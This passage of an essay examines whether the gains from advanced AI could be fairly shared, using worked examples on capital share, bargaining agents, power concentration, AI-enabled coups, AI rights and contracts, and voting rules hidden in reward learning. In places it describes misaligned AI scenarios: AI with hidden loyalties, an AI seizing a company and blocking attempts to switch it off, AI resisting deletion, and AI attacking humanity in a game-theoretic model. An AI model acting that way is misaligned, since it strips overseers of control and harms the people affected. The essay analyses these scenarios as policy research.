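The practice in this example still needs one doctor, but in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once AI and robots can replace all labour, the share of income paid to the machines' owners will rise towards 100%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, describes their premises as being that returns on capital stay high, especially for investors with access to the best opportunities, that families pass their wealth on, and that governments do little to redistribute it.

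The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to accumulate in fewer and fewer hands. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but may have unintentionally described the future. The difference is whether labour is a bottleneck. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and a growing number of machines, K, and each worker and each machine earns what one more of them would add to output. If machines need workers to run them, output might be 200K/(K + 100). If a machine can do anything a worker can, output might be (K + 100)/2. With 100 machines, output is 100 under both formulas, and workers and machines each earn half of it.

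| Machines | Can machines replace workers? | Output | Owners receive | Workers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| | Yes | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 900 | No | 180 | 18 | 162 |
| | Yes | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 9,900 | No | 198 | 2 | 196 |
| | Yes | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 |

If machines need workers to run them, extra machines soon sit idle. Machines become cheap while workers become more valuable, and the machines' owners end up with only 1% of output. If machines can instead replace workers, each added machine produces as much as the first, so the owners' share rises from 50% to 90% and then 99%. Workers still earn what they did at the start, even though output has grown fifty-fold.

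A high capital share would not be unfair in itself if everyone owned the same amount of capital. *The value of moral diversity*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that automation might concentrate wealth because capital is far more unequally distributed than labour. Imagine ten people who each earn $6 in wages, one of whom also receives $40 from owning all the machines. If full automation ends wages and raises total income from $100 to $1,000, the owner receives all of it and the others receive nothing. If all ten had owned the machines equally, the same machines doing the same work would have given each of them $100.

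### How fortunes draw apart

Even among people who own capital, differences in returns compound over time. Suppose one family has wealth of 1 that grows at 2% a year, and another has wealth of 10 that grows at 9%. After 50 years, the first has 1 × 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, and the second has 10 × 1.09⁵⁰, or about 744. The richer family's wealth has grown from 10 times the other's to about 276 times, and its share of their combined wealth has risen from 91% to 99.6%.

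Most of the widening comes from the gap in growth rates, not from the head start. If both families had started with 1, the ratio after 50 years would still be nearly 28. It would have stayed at 10 if both fortunes had grown at 9%. So it matters whether large investors can buy into good companies that small savers can't. Saving matters just as much, because if a rich family earned 9% but spent seven percentage points of it each year, its fortune would grow no faster than the poorer family's. Dividing the fortune among children doesn't narrow the gap unless richer families have more children than poorer ones.

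Whether the result is unfair depends on the standard of fairness. The poorer family is 2.7 times as rich as before, which might satisfy someone who wants only a guaranteed minimum but wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants equal shares. Someone who starts with no wealth still has none after 50 years at any rate of return. If wages have disappeared too, even the guaranteed minimum has to come from a source other than wages or investment returns.

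### Objections to a capital share of 1

Some economists expect people to keep paying for human company and skill, as they do in sport and restaurants. If everyone spent a fifth of their income on services that only people could provide, workers would receive about a fifth of all income, however good the robots became. Patel, quoted by Zvi, replies that he doesn't see why sports and restaurants would hold up the building of a Dyson sphere, an imagined structure that would capture most of a star's energy. In other words, owners who put nearly all their income into more machines would spend a shrinking part of it on waiters and footballers. The economists' argument is therefore weaker the more rich people reinvest their income instead of consuming it.

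A more familiar objection relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. But his wage could still be too low to live on. Paul Crowley, whom Zvi also quotes, asks why anyone would employ him if a model could do everything he does for less than it costs him to eat. If a machine can do an hour of typing for $1, nobody will pay a typist $20 for it. The surgeon needs her secretary only because her own time is limited, whereas people can keep making copies of an AI until they run short of chips and energy.

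Shortages of this kind would slow the growth of robot-owners' wealth, and the example's 9% return might not last 50 years. But a shortage of land or electricity raises the income of whoever owns land or power stations. It brings money back to workers only if people can supply something that machines can't.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, replies instead that law and democracy also shape outcomes. He has a point, because Trammell and Patel assume little redistribution rather than deriving it from the technology. A tax that took seven percentage points of the richer family's return would hold the ratio at 10, just as spending the money would. Voters who have lost their wages have a strong reason to ask for such a tax.

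There are two problems with relying on this. A call-centre worker in the Philippines who loses her job to an American company's software can't vote on American taxes. Voters may also have less influence by then. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes for himself, warns in *These Parchment Barriers* that a state with automated soldiers and an income from data centres might not need its people's cooperation. These are reasons a democratic remedy might fail, but Trammell and Patel's result is still best read as a forecast of what happens if nobody applies one. Zvi doubts the forecast because it rests on the unstated assumption that humans, not AIs, will go on owning the capital.

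### When everyone has an agent

So far, most people have had no AI of their own. Giving everyone a loyal AI agent would help, but it wouldn't make their shares of the gains equal if some agents negotiated better than others.

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay as much as $100. Any price between those figures benefits both of them, and there is $60 of gain to divide. The price can be written as

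price = 40 + θ × (100 − 40)

where θ is the seller's bargaining strength, from 0 to 1. Two equally good agents have a θ of 0.5 and agree on $70, so each side gains $30. If the seller's agent is stronger and θ is 0.75, the price is $85. The seller now gains $45 and the buyer $15. Neither agent has lied or disobeyed. The buyer's agent wanted to get her the best price and did as well as it could, so it is aligned in Christiano's sense.

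The buyer may not realise that anything is wrong. She was willing to pay $100 and paid $85, which looks like a good deal unless she can compare it with the price a better agent would have got. Over 200 such trades a year, the weaker agent costs her $3,000. A rich person can afford the better agent, which then makes him richer, so bargaining can produce the differences in returns that widen the gap between the two families.

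Competition limits this effect. If another seller offers the same bicycle for $72, even the best negotiator can't get $85 for his. Unequal agents therefore matter most when people have few alternatives, as with a used bicycle in a small town, the salary for a specialised job or a settlement after an accident. Giving everybody the same model would only partly help, since a person with more money could run it for longer or use a thousand copies to search for bargains. It also wouldn't change how existing wealth is distributed. A buyer who needs the bicycle today to get to work would have a weak bargaining position whichever model she used.

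A stronger agent can also reduce the total gains. Suppose it insists on $85, but the buyer's limit is $80. A sale would have given the two sides $40 to share, but now they get nothing. A user has reason to retrain an agent that loses sales by asking too much, but he has no reason to retrain one that usually wins him the larger share.

### Richer but without a say

AI can distribute political power badly, as well as income. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue, people vote for whoever offers them the best material benefits, and they are content because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes. If political power is one of the things to share, this society has plainly not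 solved its distribution problem, even if it has solved it for income.

In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick argues that AI that works as intended will, by default, gradually corrode liberal democracy, even if it makes people better off for a while. He thinks AI only has to amplify the existing trend for capital to concentrate, without malfunctioning or anyone acting maliciously. Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, has a personal stake in the subject because he found his own works in the training data of AI companies. It is very hard to predict how quickly this would happen and whether voters would react in time.

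Power is already very unequal. According to *80,000 Hours' Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men are together worth about $1 trillion. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves "extreme" for a much worse situation, in which AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes entrenched.

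*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which Forethought published in its newsletter in November, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, so it describes a risk that remains even if alignment, in this direct sense, succeeds.

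On nonplus's figures, more than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in. This bears on the argument that AI's problems are really capitalism's, because most of the danger would remain even if no company could seize power by itself, and the autocracy in the largest route need not be capitalist.

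These figures are one person's judgement. According to nonplus, the ranges are wide and combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Small changes in such inputs can change the result a lot. If a takeover needed three steps and each had a 50% chance, the total chance would be 12.5%. With a 60% chance for each step, it would be almost 22%, and few people could defend choosing one guess over the other.

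The 23% applies only if both assumptions hold, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that should put the overall risk from this source at about 11.5%. The remaining 77% includes futures in which 30 or 3,000 people are in charge, so it isn't the chance of a fair outcome.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, also worries about obedient AI. She expects every country's armed forces to depend eventually on AI for protection against everyone else's AI. She thinks this would be extremely precarious even without misalignment, particularly if AI greatly speeds up AI research. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other, but if progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years at today's pace. A government that noticed the danger would then have much less time to use the powers nonplus relies on.

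### Why obedience can make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) names three features of advanced AI that could help a small group seize power. An AI workforce might be loyal only to an institution's leader. AI systems might have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the capabilities a coup requires. Better alignment would affect each of these differently.

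Secret loyalty is a failure of direct alignment from the official operator's point of view. If an engineer trains an army's AI to obey him while it appears to obey the government, the government doesn't have the system it thinks it has. Methods for finding hidden goals in AI would help expose this.

An AI can obey its operators perfectly even if only five people have access to it, and its obedience does not extend that access to anyone else.

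Successful alignment could do harm if it makes AI systems loyal to a leader. A president who orders an illegal crackdown today has to worry that officers will refuse. If the officers were AI systems that did whatever the president wanted, the president would not have that worry. An AI system trained to obey the law before its commander might refuse, but then it would not be doing exactly what its operator wanted. This safeguard requires limiting direct alignment, and somebody has to decide on the limits.

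Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that aligned superintelligence could deal with some of the challenges that advanced AI brings, but argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. One reason is that companies have more to gain from sharing before they know who will win. Suppose three companies each have a one in three chance of winning a prize worth $300 billion. If they agree to split it equally before the race ends, each is guaranteed $100 billion instead of a gamble with the same average, so any company that dislikes risk should sign. After the race, the same agreement would cost the winner $200 billion, and its obedient, perfectly aligned AI would help it refuse.

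## Whether gains could be fairly shared if AI were misaligned

A company can refuse to share the gains from an AI that obeys it, but it may have no gains to share if the AI obeys nobody. The other half of the test is a society that has agreed on a fair division of the gains and sincerely wants to carry it out, but whose AI systems pursue goals of their own.

### Less to share, or nothing

Suppose the 1,000 residents of a town own an AI-run power company in equal shares. If the AI wastes some of its computing time, every resident's dividend falls by the same percentage, as wages and owners' income did in Pinter's model, so the residents are poorer but their dividends are still equal.

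Some failures also affect how the gains are divided. The town might use AI to decide who qualifies for cheaper heating, and the AI might wrongly reject people who make spelling mistakes on the form. The residents can still hear appeals, pay people back and retrain the system. For this purpose, misalignment is mild when people can notice and correct it, even at great expense.

If the AI takes over the company, moves the money out of reach and blocks every attempt to switch it off, each resident gets nothing. The shares are equal in the narrowest sense, but they fall below any guaranteed minimum, and the town can no longer choose a different division.

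How much the AI systems take matters less than whether people can keep the rest. If AI systems took 99% of the output of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, the remaining 1% would still be ten times what people produce today, which is plenty to share. But people who couldn't stop AI systems from taking the 99% probably couldn't stop them from taking the last 1% either.

Scott Alexander thinks most futures are near either total annihilation or unlimited abundance. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls the capture of AI's gains by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between the two. That seems to imply a much lower probability than the 23% nonplus gives for control by a handful of people, though nonplus assumes that AI systems obey.

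### What debates about wealth take for granted

Zvi agrees that inequality would grow without limit on Trammell and Patel's premises, but only with further assumptions that they leave unstated. The first column below lists five assumptions he identifies. The other two show what alignment would have to supply and what would remain a question of law or politics.

| Assumption | What alignment must supply | What it leaves open |
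|---|---|---|
| People survive and thrive | No powerful AI kills people or takes what they need to live | Whether people use obedient AI against each other |
| People control their own decisions and invest sensibly, although AI systems outthink them | AI advice that serves the person who receives it | Who can afford the best advice |
| Humans own most of the capital | AI systems don't seize it | Whether the law lets AI systems earn and own wealth |
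| Private property stays secure, however large the fortune | AI systems respect human claims | Whether governments respect them |
| A government can impose taxes and collect them | AI systems that enforce the law obey the government | Who controls the government, and whether it wants to tax |

A fair division doesn't need all five conditions. If a government owned every machine and paid everyone the same income, private fortunes wouldn't have to be secure. But people would still have to survive, and someone who wanted the fair division would have to be able to enforce it, and severe misalignment removes both of these conditions.

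Zvi especially doubts that property would be secure. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who says that property hasn't historically survived changes of this size. Zvi finds it odd that an essay calling for heavy taxes on wealth assumes property is secure, since such taxes are the gentlest way of overriding it.

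### Whether shares would protect the shareholders

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, a June 2026 essay by Fernando Borretti, argues that owning part of an AI company won't secure anyone's future, even a billionaire's. Borretti pictures the future economy as a pyramid. AI systems and robots at the base do all the work, and the state at the top enforces property rights. The owners form a thin layer in between. They don't work, fight or govern, so neither the machines nor the state depends on them.

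In a war, the state might want to take over the owners' factories. The owners could sue, but they would have no army and no skills that anyone needed. States today have a good reason not to seize businesses, because people who expect to lose their profits stop investing and working hard. An aligned AI would keep working for whoever owned it, so the state would lose very little by seizing the company that owned it.

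This part of the argument requires AI that obeys. It gives reason to doubt that property would be safe even if alignment succeeded. The outcome could still be fair, though, because the state could pay everyone an equal dividend from the factories it had seized. The argument also assumes that the rich have little political power. Borretti calls this assumption the crux and admits that he probably won't persuade people who think the rich already control the state.

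He then expects the state's own leaders to lose control. A government that has to wake its president before responding to an attack is at a disadvantage against one that lets AI respond immediately. Governments therefore hand over more decisions, until their leaders only choose from options the AI has prepared.

Borretti doubts that alignment would prevent this. He thinks a superhuman mind would come to see its loyalty to people as a defect to repair. But an AI that truly wanted to help people would have no reason to get rid of that wish, so he is predicting that alignment will fail. His other point, that people would depend on machines they could not resist, holds even if alignment works perfectly. People might all be equally rich, but they would have no power left to share.

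Some historical evidence supports the claim that ownership doesn't guarantee control. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that landowning aristocracies dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution and lost that position within 100 to 200 years, often peacefully. The parallel with AI is imperfect because the aristocrats lost power to other people, many of whom wanted votes and wages for themselves.

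### Shared goals or a good deal

An AI could try to do what its operator wants, as Christiano's definition requires, either because it shares the operator's goals or because it has other goals and gets something in return for cooperating.

Suppose a hospital wants a vaccine. One AI designs it because it wants patients to be healthy. Another cares only about discovering prime numbers, and designs the same vaccine in exchange for 1,000 hours of computing time to search for them. The hospital can't tell the two AIs apart while the deal lasts. But if the second AI finds a way to get computing time without doing the work, it has no reason to design another vaccine.

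An AI whose goal is completely different from people's can still cooperate with them through trade, provided that it does better by keeping its agreements than by breaking them. Alignment is harder in this respect, because an AI can do a lot of damage if its score omits something people care about, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed. With trade, the difficulty lies in the laws, prices and balance of power around the AI rather than in its goals.

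This makes misalignment partly a conflict over distribution. People and the prime-finding AI want the same computers for different purposes, and the hospital can't use them while the AI is looking for primes. If the AI's wishes don't count as a claim, that time is wasted. If they do, resources have to be divided between people and AI systems as well as among people.

### Why both sides might attack

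Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, use game theory in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to ask whether law could keep the peace between people and misaligned AI. They consider AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are moderately powerful. Such a system has some chance of defeating humanity but would run a real risk in trying.

Under current law, AI systems are property. A company has good reason to delete a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40% if it can get one whose goals overlap by 80%. Deletion would prevent the old system from achieving any of its goals, so that system has a strong reason to resist. Police and governments would side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable them as well.

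The model treats humanity as one player and AI as another. The payoffs measure how far each side achieves its goals, and the exact numbers are only illustrative.

| AI's choice | Humans' choice | Payoffs without rights (AI, humans) | Payoffs with rights and long-run trade (AI, humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000 |
| Attack | Don't attack | 5,000, 0 | 5,000, 0 |
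| Don't attack | Attack | 0, 5,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Don't attack | Don't attack | 3,000, 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

If the AI has no rights, it does better by attacking, whatever humans do. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

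Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, since it already expects to be deleted, but giving it a right not to be deleted might. Suppose this right is worth 1,500 to an AI that goes on working for humans, and reduces the humans' payoff by the same amount. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

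But this peace is fragile. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which leaves them with less than 3,000, so no transfer satisfies both sides. The AI also has reason to doubt that humans will honour a right that requires them to give up so much. As long as rights only divide a fixed amount, one side gains exactly what the other loses.

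### What contracts change

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts. An AI could trade a vaccine for computing time, for example, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue for damage so that nobody could force it into a deal by threatening to destroy it.

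In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack. People and AI systems can keep trading after that, so peace becomes the most valuable option for both.

Peaceful trade still isn't guaranteed, because an AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking too. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that humans will do the same. If trade is worth 9,000, a chance above 20% is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AI systems are still weak, to show that humans intend to cooperate. Humans would be giving up the chance to exploit those systems, so the grant would be more convincing than a promise.

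The result also depends on the AI's patience. The model gives later trades the same value as earlier ones. If each trade were instead worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, less than a surprise attack. So discounting could mean that no number of trades is enough, although Salib and Goldstein write that it would generally just increase the number needed.

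Peaceful trade also depends on neither side knowing which trade will be the last. If they knew, each would have a reason to attack at that point, and therefore a reason to attack just before the other did, and so on back to the first trade. An AI that could predict when human work would become useless to it might attack before then.

Evidence from human societies suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had similar abilities and needed roughly the same things to live, so it is hard to know how far the findings apply to AI.

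### A peaceful division can still be lopsided

Peace doesn't require equal shares. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from war and humans can expect 8%. A peaceful division now has to give the AI at least 72%, and humans get between 8% and 28%. Both sides still gain from peace, but the AI's strength determines most of the division.

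Humans still have to divide among themselves whatever they receive. An AI that needs computing time will pay the people who own computers. Someone with no computers and no skills the AI can use gets nothing from the deal, unless the owners share their income or a government taxes it. A treaty between people and AI systems would therefore leave the original distribution problem unsolved.

### Companies run by AI and owned by people

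*How to Count AIs*, which Goldstein and Salib wrote with the law professor Yonathan Arbel, proposes a more cautious way of letting AI systems use property, through a corporate form called the "A-corp". An A-corp could hold assets, make contracts and be sued in its own name. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it.

The main purpose of an A-corp is to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Hundreds of copies of an AI might work on one task and then disappear, leaving nobody to sue. Every official action by an A-corp would need a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions, such as the power to spend $500 but not to borrow money.

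*How to Count AIs* predicts that the managers would be careful with these permissions, because an AI with different goals could waste the A-corp's money and computing time. A-corps with careless managers would eventually run out of both. The survivors would have fairly consistent goals and something to lose, so fines could influence their behaviour even if the AI systems inside them didn't care about the law.

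If the AI is misaligned, who controls an A-corp's money may matter more than who owns it. Humans own the wealth on paper, and dividing the shares evenly would divide the profits evenly too. But suppose an A-corp earns $10 million and its AI manager spends $9.9 million of it on more computing power. The owners receive $100,000 and, like the shareholders of Patel's automated firms, may be unable to tell whether the spending was for their benefit.

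### When people have nothing to sell

Trade protects people only while they have something AI systems would trade for. People could sell land or computers, but only once. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that people's safety would then depend on the value of their work.

They think human work could stay valuable even if AI were better at everything, but this depends on which resource limits the AI. Suppose a robot needs one hour of chip time and 2 units of energy to repair a server. A human needs no chip time but uses 30 units of energy, mostly to stay alive. If chip time is worth $500 an hour and energy $1 a unit, the robot costs $502 and the human $30, so the AI hires the human. If chip time is worth $5 and energy $100, the robot costs $205 and the human $3,000. The AI then has no reason to hire people and a strong reason to take the energy that keeps them alive.

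Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would develop fusion power and end the energy shortage. It might, but it might also find it quicker to take the energy people already use. Unlike an AI that shared our goals, one that cooperated only for payment would have no reason to avoid this.

### Whether property would make AI too strong

Zvi has a different worry about AI property. The best returns would go to AI systems that somebody had instructed, directly or indirectly, to seek them. If the law lets these systems own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it, even without stealing anything. If the law forbids them to own it, they will find it very difficult to do business.

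The transfer could be slow and peaceful. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth and increase it by 20% a year, while human wealth grows by 5%. After 50 years, people are more than 11 times as rich, but AI systems own about 89% of all wealth. Wealth can buy weapons and political influence, so people's share in any later bargain could shrink from around half towards the 8% to 28% in the example above.

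Zvi expects that AI systems could respect each other's property and jointly take humans' property, even if the prospect of being made obsolete by newer models gives them a reason to protect weaker owners. He notes that powerful groups have often treated rich but powerless minorities this way.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could give an AI time to become strong enough to win a conflict with humans easily. They would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to report how they used their computing time. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI become uncontrollable, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. They also suggest making AI lose more by attacking, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if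 AI tried to take over.

In their model, rights can't make conflict more likely, because without rights both sides attack anyway. This assumes that the starting point is a prisoner's dilemma. They mention other models, including one in which each side would prefer peace if it could trust the other. In that case, better communication might be enough to keep the peace, and giving AI systems property could strengthen a rival that would have stayed peaceful without it. The proposed duties would work only while humans, or AI systems loyal to humans, were strong enough to enforce them.

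## How choosing whose goals an AI serves divides its benefits

An AI system that serves humans has to serve particular people, and those people may want different things. Suppose a hospital network uses AI to decide who gets each donated kidney. Patients who have waited longest want waiting time to count most, while younger patients want the AI to count the years of life a transplant would add. Engineers can't satisfy both groups, and the rule they choose determines who gets the kidneys.

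*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses real people's preferences to compare how different alignment methods affect welfare in kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot answers and trolley problems, in which someone has to choose whom a runaway vehicle will hit. Its main theorem connects a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to the welfare of the people the model affects. When an AI's job is to divide something, part of the distribution problem is also part of the alignment problem, but it is less clear how much of the rest is.

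### Adding up, or looking at the bottom

Economists describe a society's goals with a *social welfare function*, a formula that gives each possible outcome a score. Suppose an AI has to choose between two policies that affect two people's incomes.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| First person's income | 100 | 60 |
| Second person's income | 10 | 40 |
| Sum of incomes | 110 | 100 |
| Income of the worst-off | 10 | 40 |
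| Sum of square roots | 13.2 | 14.1 |

An AI that maximises the sum chooses A, and one that puts the worst-off first chooses B. Korinek and Balwit call the second rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. They call a function utilitarian if it adds up everyone's utility, or how well off each person is. A utilitarian AI that uses square roots, as in the earlier example of the owner and the worker, also chooses B. More generally, a utilitarian AI chooses B whenever a dollar for the poorer person counts for more than about $1.33 for the richer one.

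Social welfare functions appeal to AI developers, who already train systems to maximise a score. Korinek and Balwit warn that these functions usually depend only on outcomes, so they can leave out duties and rights that people also care about. They imagine a perfectly altruistic operator who wants only what society wants. Her AI would be socially aligned as long as she understood society correctly, but she would become a well-meaning dictator if society changed its mind and she didn't notice.

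### Three plans and no winner

The obvious way to avoid such a dictator is to ask people what the AI should do. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal vote on how an AI should divide $100.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Plan 2 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Plan 3 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

If each person votes for whichever plan pays them more, Ben and Cal prefer Plan 2 to Plan 1, Ann and Cal prefer Plan 3 to Plan 2, and Ann and Ben prefer Plan 1 to Plan 3. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described cycles like this in 1785. An AI instructed to follow the majority can't choose a plan, because a majority prefers another plan to each one. If the plans are voted on in pairs, whoever sets the order can choose the winner. Plan 3 wins if the first vote is between Plans 1 and 2, and Plan 1 wins if it is between Plans 2 and 3.

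An equal split would beat all three plans by two votes to one, but it would lose to a plan that gave Ann and Ben $50 each and Cal nothing. Under any division, two of the three can gain by taking money from the third. So when people vote selfishly on how to share a fixed sum, a majority will always prefer some other division.

Cycles seem to be rare in real elections, where people don't vote only on their own share of a fixed sum. They may be more common in AI training. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, if people's preferences can take any form, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as more people rate an AI's answers.

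The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. He asked for a method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking that would meet several conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains:

- The result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- The method works whatever people's preferences are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
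- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no method meets all five of Arrow's conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some conclude from this that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion, while others think some of the conditions are unreasonable.

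Arrow's methods use only rankings, so they ignore the difference between losing $1 and losing $50. For questions of income, an AI can instead compare amounts, using the sum or the worst-off rule, and neither can produce a cycle. Both rank Plans 1, 2 and 3 equally, and the worst-off rule ranks the equal split above them. An AI can therefore have a consistent goal for distribution, but somebody has to choose the formula, which brings back the disagreement between supporters of A and B.

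### What nearly everyone agrees on

Korinek and Balwit answer that an AI should follow society's ranking wherever there is one. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. Ann, Ben and Cal would all prefer any of Plans 1, 2 and 3 to a plan that gave them only $5 each, so a socially aligned AI would never choose the $5 plan. But it would have no instructions for choosing among the other three.

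In some cases, people who disagree may still agree to let the operator decide, as most societies do with the design of a new product. In others, Korinek and Balwit expect any choice the AI makes to be contentious. Disputes about distribution are often of this second kind. When the sum is fixed, giving anyone more means giving someone else less, so selfish people never agree unanimously on a change.

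Korinek and Balwit suggest accepting near-universal agreement instead, which would settle more questions. In a town of 1,000 people, 999 might agree that one man shouldn't own everything. But 999 might also agree to seize one woman's house and share the proceeds. Rights can prevent this. Korinek and Balwit treat rights as a way to record the part of the ranking that people accept, since rights guarantee certain things and leave the rest open. However, a property right that protects the woman's house might also protect the man's fortune, and people disagree about how far it should.

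Larger groups also agree on less, so a club could give its AI more detailed instructions than humanity could. LaCroix similarly argues that the "human values" everyone shares, such as justice and welfare, are too abstract to guide a machine's actions.

### How training already counts votes

Developers have to train AI before this disagreement ends, and their methods already combine people's preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of answers. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model that scores answers, and then train the AI to produce answers with high scores.

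Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this procedure contains a hidden voting rule. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, it ranks answers by the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question about how a city should spend a windfall. They prefer a tax cut to spending the money on the poorest district by 55 to 45. Now add a clumsier version of the poorest-district answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. The tax cut still beats each alternative 55 to 45, so its average vote share is 55%. The original poorest-district answer gets 45% against the tax cut and 100% against the clumsier version, so it now wins with an average of 72.5%, although nobody has changed their mind.

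This breaks Arrow's last condition, and Halpern and colleagues think the problem is especially likely to matter for language models, because they produce many versions of the same answer. Developers often simplify the data by keeping only the majority's choice in each comparison. Training then follows a different rule, ranking answers by how many comparisons they win. The tax cut wins both of its comparisons, so it comes first again. A seemingly technical choice about how to prepare data can therefore change which policy an AI recommends.

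Real training uses limited data and has to generalise to new questions, so it won't follow either rule exactly. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count tends to favour answers that few people strongly dislike, which critics consider a bias towards blandness.

The choice of raters also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the ratings come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model doesn't learn society's preferences. If 80 of the 100 raters had lived in the poorest district, that answer might have won even without a copy.

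### For whom, and at what cost

LaCroix concludes that we should ask whether an AI is aligned enough, for whom and with what sacrifices, since it makes little sense to ask simply whether it is aligned. Suppose a delivery company's AI cuts the average delivery from 40 minutes to 35 by removing drivers' breaks from the schedule. The system becomes better aligned with the company and its customers but worse aligned with the drivers.

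He divides the people involved into "shareholders", who build, deploy, use or profit from a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. His shareholders include customers and regulators as well as people who own stock. He expects the most serious misalignment when the two groups are different people, as when a system increases a company's profit but harms the public.

LaCroix also proposes a "scaling hypothesis": alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, spread to more uses and affect a wider variety of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had one well-defined goal and affected few people with competing interests. A chatbot used in schools, hospitals and newsrooms has to deal with many conflicting interests. He supports the hypothesis with examples like these rather than with measurements or a proof.

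If LaCroix is right, nobody will ever finish aligning a general-purpose AI. He calls talk of "solving" the problem a category mistake and wants institutions to keep managing it. Regulators and liability law can limit the goals companies give their systems. Audits can reveal what those systems do. Public consultation can give people like the drivers a say.

This account treats much of distribution as part of alignment, since it counts the drivers' lost breaks as an alignment failure. But unions and employers have long argued about breaks, and calling the dispute misalignment doesn't settle how long the breaks should be. Although LaCroix's questions help identify who is losing, deciding whether they should lose still requires a standard of fairness.

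### Choosing principles fairly

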